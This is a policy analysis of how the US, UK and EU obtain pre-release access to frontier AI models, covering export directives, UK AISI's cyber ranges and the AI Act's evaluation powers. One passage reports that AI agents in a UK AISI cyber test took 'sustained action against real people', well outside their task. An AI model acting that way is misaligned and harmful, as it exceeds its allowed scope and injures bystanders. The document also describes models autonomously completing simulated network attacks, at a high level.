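Less than two weeks after the directive, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before releasing it. Axios' source explained that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve it first.

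OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June, the same day that Lutnick eased the rules for Mythos 5. It supplied the model to about 20 partners through Amazon's cloud service, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirmed that the company was acting at the government's request. It called the arrangement a "short-term step" and objected to making it permanent, because that would keep the best tools from users, cyber defenders and "global partners".

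Some commentators had wondered whether Commerce singled out Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. The GPT-5.6 request makes that less likely to be the full explanation, since OpenAI had no comparable quarrel and still faced a restriction. But OpenAI got a request and time to plan, while Anthropic got an order that took effect immediately. This difference may have arisen because OpenAI had been discussing its model with the White House for weeks, or because Fable 5 was already on the market.

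Axios' source described the partners as "government-approved", whereas OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. By July, according to two people familiar with the matter cited by CNBC, Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the lists of organisations that receive their cyber models. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI those of a similar programme called Daybreak.

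According to one of CNBC's sources, a new programme called Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of these decisions. Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse for information about software flaws, of the kind Executive Order 14409 called for. Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, but has no role in choosing who gets a model. Developers and officials select partners together under the published text, so using Gold Eagle to approve partners would go beyond it.

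A White House official denied that the government gives "approvals for AI releases" and called participation voluntary. This may be literally true if officials never sign an approval, even if labs will not supply an organisation that officials object to. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* concluded that the government had gained control over the distribution of frontier AI. That overstates its control over ordinary launches, since Anthropic had put Fable 5 back on sale worldwide on 1 July. For restricted releases, the article's conclusion fits the available evidence better than the official denial does.

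A government that checks the customer list for a cyber model has not necessarily objected to a confidential test by an ally's institute. But once officials expect to be told who will receive a model, a lab has a reason to ask them about foreign testers too.

### Britain loses access and regains it

Before Britain lost the chance to test a model, its Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the latest ones. The Financial Times reported the order in August, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language retelling of a later Financial Times article. The June directive had already alarmed other allies. The European Commission had responded that security was a shared problem and that American measures should not discriminate against partners.

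On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and restricted it to American organisations. UK AISI did not get to test it before release. According to ITPro, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of such an evaluation. A British source told the Financial Times that national security officials feared this was the start of a trend. Foreign bodies could still get an advanced Anthropic model, but not the newest one. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 that month.

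On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that ONCD had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The report then no longer rested only on American sources, since the government that was losing access had confirmed it.

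ITPro connected the request to the models launched on 22 September. If that is right, UK AISI missed the chance to test them early but could use them after launch like any other customer. It lost more with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not supplying that model to anyone outside the United States. ITPro wrote in a subheading that Anthropic had declined for a second time, but the article described only a request and did not establish which models UK AISI had missed.

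On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again give UK AISI models before release without conflicting with the White House. Reuters carried the story without immediate comment from the administration, OpenAI or Anthropic (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The Reuters account mentions no conditions, so it is unclear whether American agencies would still get access first.

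The next day Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest models. The only one he named was Google's, though the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He credited the testing to conversations with the US government. But he told reporters that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

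On 9 October a new White House task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models, a stricter approach than the voluntary scheme of June. By November, US CAISI's staff were also reporting informally to a White House office. A lab that wants to know whether it may share a model with an ally may therefore have to ask people close to the president, and their priorities can change faster than those of a measurement agency.

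### Was this the policy for "every new frontier model"?

The senior official who told Politico that the September request was standing policy said the reason was that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before labs shared the models with partners.

UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra before release is hard to reconcile with US control over access, unless American agencies had finished with the model first. The Cabinet Office's statement of around 9 September partly supports that possibility. The spokesperson dated the test to "only last week", which would put it in the final days before Astra's launch, when an American review could well have been over. But the phrase might refer loosely to the launch rather than the test.

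Fable 5 is stronger evidence against the official's claim. Anthropic listed both the US government and UK AISI among the organisations that tested the model's safeguards in the weeks before 9 June. It did not give separate dates, so the US may have started slightly earlier, but there is no sign that British testers had to wait for the US to finish its review. Fable 5 was also a new frontier model, which the administration later considered dangerous enough to cut off all foreigners' access.

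The official may have meant only that American agencies review every important model and prefer to do so first. The testing agreements with US CAISI and the 30-day window both fit that reading. In that case, the instruction to keep British testers waiting would have been new in September. If both companies had already been following a firm rule, ONCD would hardly have needed to make a new request, unless it repeated the request for each model.

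On this evidence, the official described a preference as a consistent policy. The government probably wanted to go first from June onward but did not always insist that UK AISI wait. The October reversal also fits a preference better than a fixed rule, since officials dropped the request within weeks of it becoming public.

### Who decided to withhold Mythos 5.1?

Neither Anthropic nor the US government has publicly explained why UK AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1. The Financial Times said Anthropic had declined to submit the model, which makes the decision sound like the company's own. Some Whitehall officials suspected that the company had acted at the administration's request, but they had no confirmation when the newspaper spoke to them.

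Anthropic's launch announcement supports their suspicion. The company said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government to expand access" to more partners at home and abroad, which it would have had less need to do if it had limited access purely by its own choice. The restriction also followed nationality. UK AISI's director wrote that no organisation outside the United States had the model, so his institute's lack of access was not due to some fault of its own. The partners allowed to use Mythos 5 under Lutnick's letter of 26 June had also been American.

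Politico reported in September that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to ONCD's request so far, and Stan's account gives Mythos 5.1 as the example. The published accounts do not date the request, so ONCD might have made it before 1 September, or it might have asked for a restriction that Anthropic had already adopted to be applied more widely.

The best evidence that Anthropic made its own choice is that OpenAI gave UK AISI access to Astra before its launch in the same month. If the White House told both companies to exclude British testers, OpenAI either ignored the instruction or had already satisfied it by letting American agencies finish testing first. If officials approached only Anthropic, their "policy" did not cover every frontier model.

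Anthropic may also have held the model back without being asked. It had lost its two best products for 18 days in June, was still in conflict with the Pentagon, and was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public within weeks, so a second export directive would have come at a bad time. Early testing by UK AISI would have produced useful findings, but it could have provoked the US officials whose cooperation the company needed. A cautious company might well check with those officials first, or stay within the limits it believed they wanted.

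A fear that UK AISI in particular would leak the model explains much less. Anthropic had previously given the institute versions with no safeguards. It also gave no sign in its announcement of distrusting foreign testers, and it promised to bring in international partners as quickly as possible.

Anthropic therefore most probably kept Mythos 5.1 inside the United States because the government wanted it to, whether officials asked or the company anticipated their wishes. A document or a named official could still show otherwise. The reason mattered for UK AISI because British ministers would have needed to persuade Anthropic if the company had simply lost interest in British testing. They went to Washington instead, and by 12 October they were confident that the institute could test the latest models.

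### Should American agencies go first?

The argument for giving American agencies a head start is that they can fix software before more people are able to exploit its flaws. A model such as Mythos can find flaws that a program's makers do not know about, and anyone else with the model may find the same ones. Agencies that receive it first can search federal networks and other important systems, report what they find and distribute patches. Each additional organisation with access creates another opportunity for theft or misuse, so briefly limiting access has some value.

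Unlike foreign institutes, American agencies can compare a model's abilities with classified knowledge of what hostile states are attempting, and the US Commerce Department can restrict a model if the findings are serious enough.

These are good reasons for letting the United States begin early, but weaker reasons for keeping an allied institute out until it has finished. British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, so prompt reports of flaws from British testers would help American defenders too. The order's threshold also concerns only cyber capabilities, while UK AISI tests for biological misuse and weaknesses in safeguards as well. The need to patch American computers does not explain why those tests should wait.

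Waiting for American testers to finish could easily use up all the time UK AISI has before launch. Suppose a lab has a nearly finished model 40 days before launch. If both governments' testers start together, each has up to 40 days. If the Americans first take their full 30 days, UK AISI has ten, and the developers learn of any serious flaw it finds just before launch. Officials have also asked to receive models as close to release as possible, which makes the problem worse. If a lab delivered a model 30 days before launch, UK AISI would have no time to test it unless the lab delayed the launch.

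A second institute is also useful because different tests can produce different results, as the American and British cyber tests of o1 did in 2024. The weakness that led to the June directive surfaced after thousands of hours of testing by several organisations, which is an argument for having more testers before launch.

The public would lose information as well. UK AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview within a week of the model's announcement. Under Executive Order 14409, the tests and the threshold are classified, so outsiders may never learn how a model scored or why the government was concerned. Hurel fears that such decisions will push other countries to build their own systems. By the time she wrote, a British coalition including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK had announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

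She also cautions against overrating pre-release access, because laboratory tests imperfectly predict what a model will do in real use. Losing a few days would probably do little harm if UK AISI could test the same model thoroughly after launch. The harm is greater with a model like Mythos 5.1, which no foreign institute could use even after launch. The tests of Fable 5 suggest that the two governments don't have to test one after the other. Both attacked its safeguards before launch, and nobody has publicly claimed that the British work delayed the American review or put American systems at risk.

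## How the UK institute gained access without legal power

Britain has little power to force an American lab to cooperate. No British law requires companies to submit models for testing, and the country's one large frontier developer, Google DeepMind, belongs to the American company Alphabet. Yet UK AISI tested an unreleased Anthropic model within eight months of opening, and it has since come to test regularly for OpenAI too.

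### From promises to tests

In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak told a London technology conference that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. UK AISI did not exist yet, and its predecessor, the Foundation Model Taskforce, had £100 million in funding but no chairman. The government appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to the post later that month.

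Sunak obtained a wider promise on 2 November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and several other companies accepted that governments should help to test the next generation of models before and after release. The statement was not legally binding and set no timetable. Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the European Union also backed it and received much the same promise as Britain, so the promise cannot explain why Britain got more access.

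The labs were slow to act on it. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that companies were pressing the institute for details of its tests, including how long they would take. In April Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading lab to have allowed anything close to pre-release access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very hard to do. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, complained that companies could not satisfy a separate body in every country and described the American institute as Meta's main partner.

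The institute could address Clark's objection by making its tests quicker and easier to accommodate. Clegg's objection was harder to answer because it applied to any second institute, however good.

In May 2024 UK AISI published its first results, which covered five models that were already public and used colours in place of their names. The next month it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch, the first clearly confirmed pre-release test. About two months earlier, Anthropic had doubted that such tests were practical.

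The public memoranda came later. Anthropic signed one with the British government in February 2025, and OpenAI signed one in July. Google DeepMind agreed a research memorandum with UK AISI in December 2025, which the institute presented as an expansion of existing work, and Microsoft announced its agreement in May 2026. Anthropic had shared an unreleased model eight months before it signed anything in public, so the memoranda look more like a record of working relationships than their cause. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda cover both security research and the use of AI in public services. Google DeepMind's concentrates on joint research, such as research into monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

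### What Britain could offer

An early start helped, but perhaps less than people assume, since the American institute dates from the same month as the British one and Japan's opened only three months later. But Britain already had a team at work, because the Taskforce had been hiring since the summer of 2023. Ministers had also made testing a personal project of the prime minister, so a lab that refused it would have been turning down his office.

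The British institute stood out more clearly for its funding. On top of the Taskforce's original £100 million, the government promised to maintain its 2024–25 funding each year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. By 2025 UK AISI gave its budget as £66 million a year. The American institute began with about $10 million for the 2024 financial year, and it still signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August. An institute whose government has power over the labs therefore doesn't need a large budget to get access. Britain had no such power, and its funding paid for staff and tests that might make a lab want to cooperate.

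UK AISI had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024, when it announced plans to open an office in San Francisco to recruit there and work more closely with the labs. By its own account, it had more than 100 by October 2026, including senior former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at both companies. People like him know what a lab can easily supply and which information it will guard. The institute recruited them although it pays less than the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out.

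The UK institute's team was about a third of its later size when the first confirmed pre-release test took place, so it did not gain access because of its size. The team's quality may have mattered more, which fits OpenAI's 2025 praise for its government partners' expertise.

Computing power probably mattered less than money or staff. Ministers promised the institute priority use of Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer in Bristol, which helps with the institute's own research. But labs normally run their models on their own machines during a test, so the institute needs enough computing to host the test and enough money to pay for usage. In the Zero Energy test of late 2026, a typical successful attack by the newest model cost $168.

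The institute's ties to British intelligence are better documented than the effect of those ties on the labs. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, whose director sat on the Taskforce's advisory board from 2023. The centre now advises UK AISI on the design of its cyber tests. This gives labs access to people who see real attacks on British networks, and Anthropic has named such knowledge as a benefit of working with governments. Even a capable intelligence agency is of little use to a lab unless its specialists take part in the tests. Canada belongs to the same intelligence alliance as Britain, but its institute has not had the same access.

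Britain's close relationship with the US government helped it gain access for most of this period. The two governments agreed in April 2024 to cooperate on testing, so a lab could expect the British findings to reach American officials. The interruption of September 2026 showed the risk of relying on this relationship.

The remaining explanation is that labs talk more freely to a body that can't punish them. A lab that shows a regulator an unprotected model may be supplying evidence for a fine. British politics provided a rough test of this idea. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he intended to make the labs' voluntary testing commitments legally binding and to turn the institute into a separate public body. OpenAI's o1 summary, which included British test results, came out the following month, and Anthropic signed its memorandum in February 2025. The prospect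 of a testing law did not stop either company from cooperating, and they may even have cooperated more readily in the hope of making a law unnecessary. But neither company had yet faced an actual inspector, and the Japanese and Canadian institutes, which also lack legal powers, have not gained the same access.

These causes occurred together in one country, so nobody can measure how much each contributed. The evidence is strongest for skilled staff with good tests, because they address the complaint labs made in 2024 and labs have since described using the results. Friendly relations with Washington were probably necessary too. The two large cyber evaluations of 2026 show more precisely what a lab gets in return for access.

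### The Mythos Preview evaluation

UK AISI's April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model attacks on its own. The range, called The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company, and its designers built a route through it. Completing the attack takes 32 steps, so a model has to plan, recover from mistakes and keep going, whereas an ordinary exam question tests one skill at a time.

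Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer saved version of the model later succeeded in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system that no earlier model had passed, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Chance could easily explain the difference between three and six successes in ten attempts, so these scores are a poor guide to which model is better. They are much better evidence that models had begun to finish the whole attack.

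The evaluation gave Anthropic support from a government body within a week of the company's decision to restrict the model. Without that support, outsiders might have dismissed its warnings as advertising. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI then concluded from the GPT-5.5 result that the gains in hacking ability were not limited to one family of models. Neither lab could easily have found this out alone, because rivals do not usually give each other unreleased models with the protections removed.

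The evaluation has clear limits. A model that can cross a weakly defended network with a planted weakness may fail against a company with good defences and alert staff. UK AISI very probably tested the first version before release, but it reported on the newer version when partners already had the model.

### The Zero Energy test

UK AISI spent five months building a harder cyber range, Zero Energy, with the American security firm SpecterOps. It simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The NCSC helped review its security design, and this time the builders did not plant a route for the attacker. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

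The institute tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off. It gave them a goal and access to the network, but no login details. Two of the models succeeded in every run they completed.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

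A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months it took to build the test, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that building a test and passing it are different tasks. Nobody has reported how long human attackers would need.

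The two Astra models also worked in a way UK AISI had not seen before in its ranges. They formed hypotheses about unfamiliar problems, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The institute thought this might point to stronger independent problem-solving beyond hacking.

UK AISI listed many reasons for caution. The range had automated protection but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. Its computers lacked the latest patches, and one Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. Unlike most company networks, this one was small and had no cloud services or real users. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the designers had intended, roughly what an intruder would have after gaining a first foothold. The next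 version will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start inside it.

Other limits of the tests may have made the model look less capable than it is. The institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because the model could do better with a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding it.

Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the test as proof that AI can break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

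UK AISI ran the test on GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*), before OpenAI launched the model on 17 November. It is less clear when the institute ran the test on GPT-6 Astra. When that model came out on 3 September, the institute's highest-risk cyber tests were on hold after an accident of its own. UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra in other ways before launch, but it may well have run this test afterwards.

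OpenAI got a useful result for very little effort. Twelve runs at the median cost come to about $2,000, and the whole test took four days. Most of the work was in building the range, which the institute had already done. A new institute would need months of similar work before it could offer a lab as much as quickly.

The findings supported OpenAI's own judgement that both Astra models had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for users who wanted broader cyber help. OpenAI did not say that the British results had led to these measures, and four days would have left little time to design them.

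Private testers can offer some of the same benefits. SecureBio, an American nonprofit that studies biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, two weeks before the Zero Energy runs began. It found that an early version rarely refused one kind of dangerous biological request when OpenAI switched off the separate filters. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). This is a clearer example of a test changing a model than any yet published about Zero Energy. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, citing OpenAI's system card, notes that in cybersecurity the private firm Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, while UK AISI placed the new model at the frontier. The institute is no longer the only outside tester, so its advantage over such firms lies in its government expertise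 and official standing.

### The institute's own accident

UK AISI has also made a serious mistake. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken "sustained action against real people", well outside their task. The institute had given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Zero Energy ran without internet access.

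Shortly after the accident, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States, not just UK AISI. The accident could have made Anthropic more cautious, but OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra at about the same time. Six weeks after the tests resumed, OpenAI also gave UK AISI access to an unreleased model with its cyber safeguards off. Several labs had suffered similar accidents that year, which may have made them more forgiving.

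### Does goodwill make the institute timid?

An institute that depends on the labs' consent has a reason not to upset them. It could soften a finding, delay a report or avoid asking for access a company would rather not give. The UK institute is under more pressure because it is part of a government ministry that wants the labs to invest in Britain and supply its public services.

The early record partly supports the critics. UK AISI withheld the names of the models in its first published results, and it later withheld its biology findings on o1. Safety could justify keeping the biology findings private, but it less clearly justifies withholding the names of models that were already publicly available.

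The institute has since become more open. It names the models it tests, and it published the Zero Energy results two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's launch. That report is weak evidence of independence, however, because its findings matched OpenAI's own risk rating. The institute's handling of GPT-5.5 is stronger evidence. OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with the model's cyber safeguards and that outside testers had confirmed the fix. UK AISI could have stayed silent, but it stated publicly that it had not been able to check the final version properly.

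The same case shows how little the institute can do when a lab does not give it what it needs. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public had only OpenAI's word that the final safeguards worked. UK AISI could report the gap but could not delay the launch to close it, so its lack of power did more visible harm here than any lack of courage.

UK AISI has never claimed to decide whether a model is fit for release. Its February 2024 description of its methods said that it was not a regulator and would not declare any system safe. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, according to a government annual report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. The tests were useful to labs only if the institute told them about those flaws, so private candour is part of what it offers. The public can't see whether it was equally frank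 about findings that it never published.

### Proposals for legal powers

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Kyle's plan that November would have made the companies' testing promises enforceable. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, argued the same year that voluntary access was too weak and that the state needed powers to obtain information and hold back unsafe models. Two years later, UK AISI still had no such powers.

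A legal right to test would have helped with GPT-5.5. Parliament could require a lab to give the institute the final version of a model a set number of days before its British launch, with enough technical support for a proper test. The institute could then publish an awkward finding without worrying that it would lose access to the next model. Each company could also be more confident that its rivals would cooperate, and would lose less by agreeing to a delay that applied to all of them.

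The same law would have done much less about Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic did not supply that model to anyone in Britain and a rule tied to British sales would not have covered it. Parliament could write a broader rule, but Britain would struggle to enforce it against a company whose staff and servers are in the United States, especially if American officials had asked the company to refuse. A lab that found the test too burdensome could also launch late in Britain, or not at all. Britain is a valuable market but a small part of the world market, and a delay would hurt its users.

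Legal powers might also change how the labs treat the institute. Labs whose engineers now explain a weakness in a weekly call might send lawyers instead, and hand over only what the law requires. Giving the powers to a separate regulator and leaving UK AISI as a technical adviser could limit this. But the labs would still have to believe that nothing they told the adviser would reach the regulator, and a regulator that never learned of serious flaws would be of little use.

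Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the institute less dependent on early access. They want it to help British testing companies become trusted suppliers and to lead research on subjects such as tracing what AI agents do. Other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, UK AISI's free software for running tests. This work would keep the institute useful during another interruption, but ministers would not learn from it what an unreleased model can do.

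The government has so far shown more interest in diplomacy than in a testing law. The day before UK AISI published the Zero Energy results, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI had reached a "tipping point". He promised to put it at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and said he hoped for a global agreement, according to The Jakarta Post.

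## Whether the EU's legal power brings earlier access

Britain tests models before release even though it has no legal right to access them. The EU's AI Office has been able to demand access to a model since 2 August 2026, and to seek a fine if the developer refuses, but there is no public sign that it has tested a model before release. Most of its powers begin only when a developer brings a model to the European market, which is usually too late for a pre-release test.

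### What the AI Act allows

The European Commission's mildest power is to request information. Under *Article 91*, it can ask a developer for the technical documents that the Act requires the developer to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline.

The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating the model itself. The office can check compliance when the documents have not settled the matter. It can also investigate a systemic risk, roughly a danger serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It does not have to wait for a document request to fail before investigating a systemic risk. In both cases the office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

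On 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before these powers took effect, the Commission adopted detailed rules on access in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Under these rules, the Commission can request access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, and can ask to inspect and change the system's state during a test. This access can be as extensive as that of the lab's own employees. The Commission can also make the lab switch off any logging of what the testers do. OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention weights in their accounts of working with the American and British institutes, so on paper the AI Office can ask for more than the two labs have described giving either institute.

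A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. Christoph calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet. He puts the maximum fine for refusing access at only 1%, but the official text contains no 1% cap. The Commission must hear the company before it decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

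The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it. In urgent cases, the July rules let it keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act.

### What a lab has to send under the Code of Practice

Most large labs follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and the French company Mistral have signed it, while Meta has not. For models with systemic risk, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets these deadlines:

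| What the lab sends | When the AI Office should have it |
|---|---|
| Safety framework, on how the lab assesses and reduces risks | Within five business days of the lab approving it, which must happen at least two weeks before the model goes on the market |
| Model Report, on the particular model | By the day the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the lab sends an interim report first |
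| Updated Model Report | Within five business days of the lab approving the update, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions |
| First report of a serious incident | Two to 15 days after the lab learns that its model was involved, depending on the harm |

Suppose a lab with no framework launches its model on Monday 7 September. It has to approve a framework by 24 August, and the AI Office has to receive it by 31 August. The Model Report is due on launch day, but if the office thinks the lab is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive as late as 28 September. The office would therefore have a general description of the lab's methods a week before launch, and might wait until three weeks after launch for the full report. A lab that already has an approved framework may have nothing new to send before launch.

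The Model Report is detailed when it does arrive. In it, the lab explains why it considers the risks acceptable, gives its test results and includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The lab also outlines how it expects to develop the model over the next six months. The AI Office can use the report to question the lab's reasoning and decide what to ask next, but not to put its own questions to the model.

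The lab may black out parts of the report only if national security laws that apply to it require this. That exception could matter a good deal for an American lab. For example, the EU might never see results from the classified cyber tests under Executive Order 14409.

The Code requires independent evaluators to test a model before launch, unless it is similar to one that has already passed a full assessment or the lab has searched for a qualified tester without success. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough for most tests. Testers should also get the version with the fewest safeguards when the test calls for it.

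But the lab chooses the evaluators. The Code's first draft called for testing before deployment "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The final provision on outside evaluators does not name the AI Office. Under it, evaluators need expertise, good security and a promise to protect commercial secrets, and UK AISI could probably meet these conditions. A lab might therefore fulfil part of its European duties by giving UK AISI early access. The AI Office would then receive UK AISI's report, if available, along with the lab's own, as far as confidentiality allowed.

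### Before a model goes on the market

Article 92 applies to general-purpose models. Springlex's online copy of the provision, *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, includes the Act's definition of these models, which excludes any that a developer is using for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. On a plain reading, the AI Office can't demand access to a prototype that a lab is still preparing for launch.

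The Commission has one argument for stepping in earlier, its view that in-house use can sometimes count as placing a model on the market. If Anthropic's staff needed Mythos Preview to build products sold in Europe, the Commission could argue that the model was on the market from February 2026, when they began using it. The Commission would first have to know about the model, and then prove that the use was essential. It had no enforcement powers in February, and there is no public record of it making this argument since.

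The emergency power to keep a model off the market might also give the Commission some influence before launch, because a lab facing such an order could offer to have the model tested to avoid it. But the Commission would need preliminary evidence that the lab had broken the Act, which is hard to gather about a model it has not seen. The order would also stop the model's sale without letting anyone test it.

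The European Commission applies the AI Act's rules to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, but it has little to enforce if a lab withholds a model from Europe altogether. Laura Caroli, a researcher who was involved in drafting the Act, gave this as the reason the EU had little role when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview.

Mythos 5 is a less clear case. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic has sold Fable 5 worldwide since July. Article 92 refers to the model, not to a product built on it, and the July rules allow access as deep as an employee's. The AI Office could therefore argue that it may examine Fable 5 without its safeguards, which would give it something very close to Mythos 5. Anthropic could answer that it had never placed the unrestricted version on the market. The AI Office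 could make the same argument about Mythos 5.1 only if Anthropic also sold a version of that model in Europe.

### Five months of talks over Mythos

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, it named 12 American technology companies as its main partners and gave access to about 40 other, unnamed organisations. Politico then contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's BSI confirmed it was in talks with Anthropic about the model, The Decoder reported. The BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, said the talks had given her agency insight into how the model worked but no chance to test it. The AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic under the Code but did not say whether they had discussed Mythos. By then, UK AISI had already published its test results.

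Pressure on Anthropic grew in May, when thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA to get access. Anthropic declined an invitation to a hearing of Parliament's internal market committee on 6 May, citing short notice. At the hearing, AI Office director Lucilla Sioli said her staff's analysis of Mythos showed significant capabilities. The office had no access to the model, so this analysis presumably relied on what Anthropic and others had published or told it.

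Not everyone thought the exclusion was urgent. LaCasse reports that Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the committee that companies were already using less sophisticated models to find and patch their own flaws. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, said the discussion was about all the new models that would change cyber preparedness, not only Mythos, and that the EU should not forget basic protections in the meantime.

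OpenAI made its offer while Anthropic was under this pressure. On 11 May Politico reported that George Osborne, a former British chancellor, had written to the Commission on OpenAI's behalf and that the company had begun contacting member states. The offer concerned GPT-5.5 Cyber, a finished model in restricted release, so officials could have learned something about its abilities by using it, but they would not have been testing it before release.

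Around 1 June, Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, which was also a restricted release. The agency could not start using the model until the two sides had set up a secure arrangement. In mid-June, CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, listed ENISA among the organisations that already had Mythos, nearly three months before the agency got access.

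The American export directive of 12 June then meant that, for 18 days, any such arrangement required a US licence. Most of the delay had other causes, because ENISA waited another ten weeks after Washington lifted the controls. During those weeks the White House was reportedly asking to approve the organisations that received Anthropic's cyber models. The White House may therefore have caused some of the wait, and security arrangements or Anthropic's own caution may also have contributed. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said how much of the delay each caused.

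On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to the AFP report *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Anthropic had released the model to its partners three months earlier, so ENISA was testing a finished model that others were already using. Nobody has said which configuration ENISA received. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out that different safeguards could change the results.

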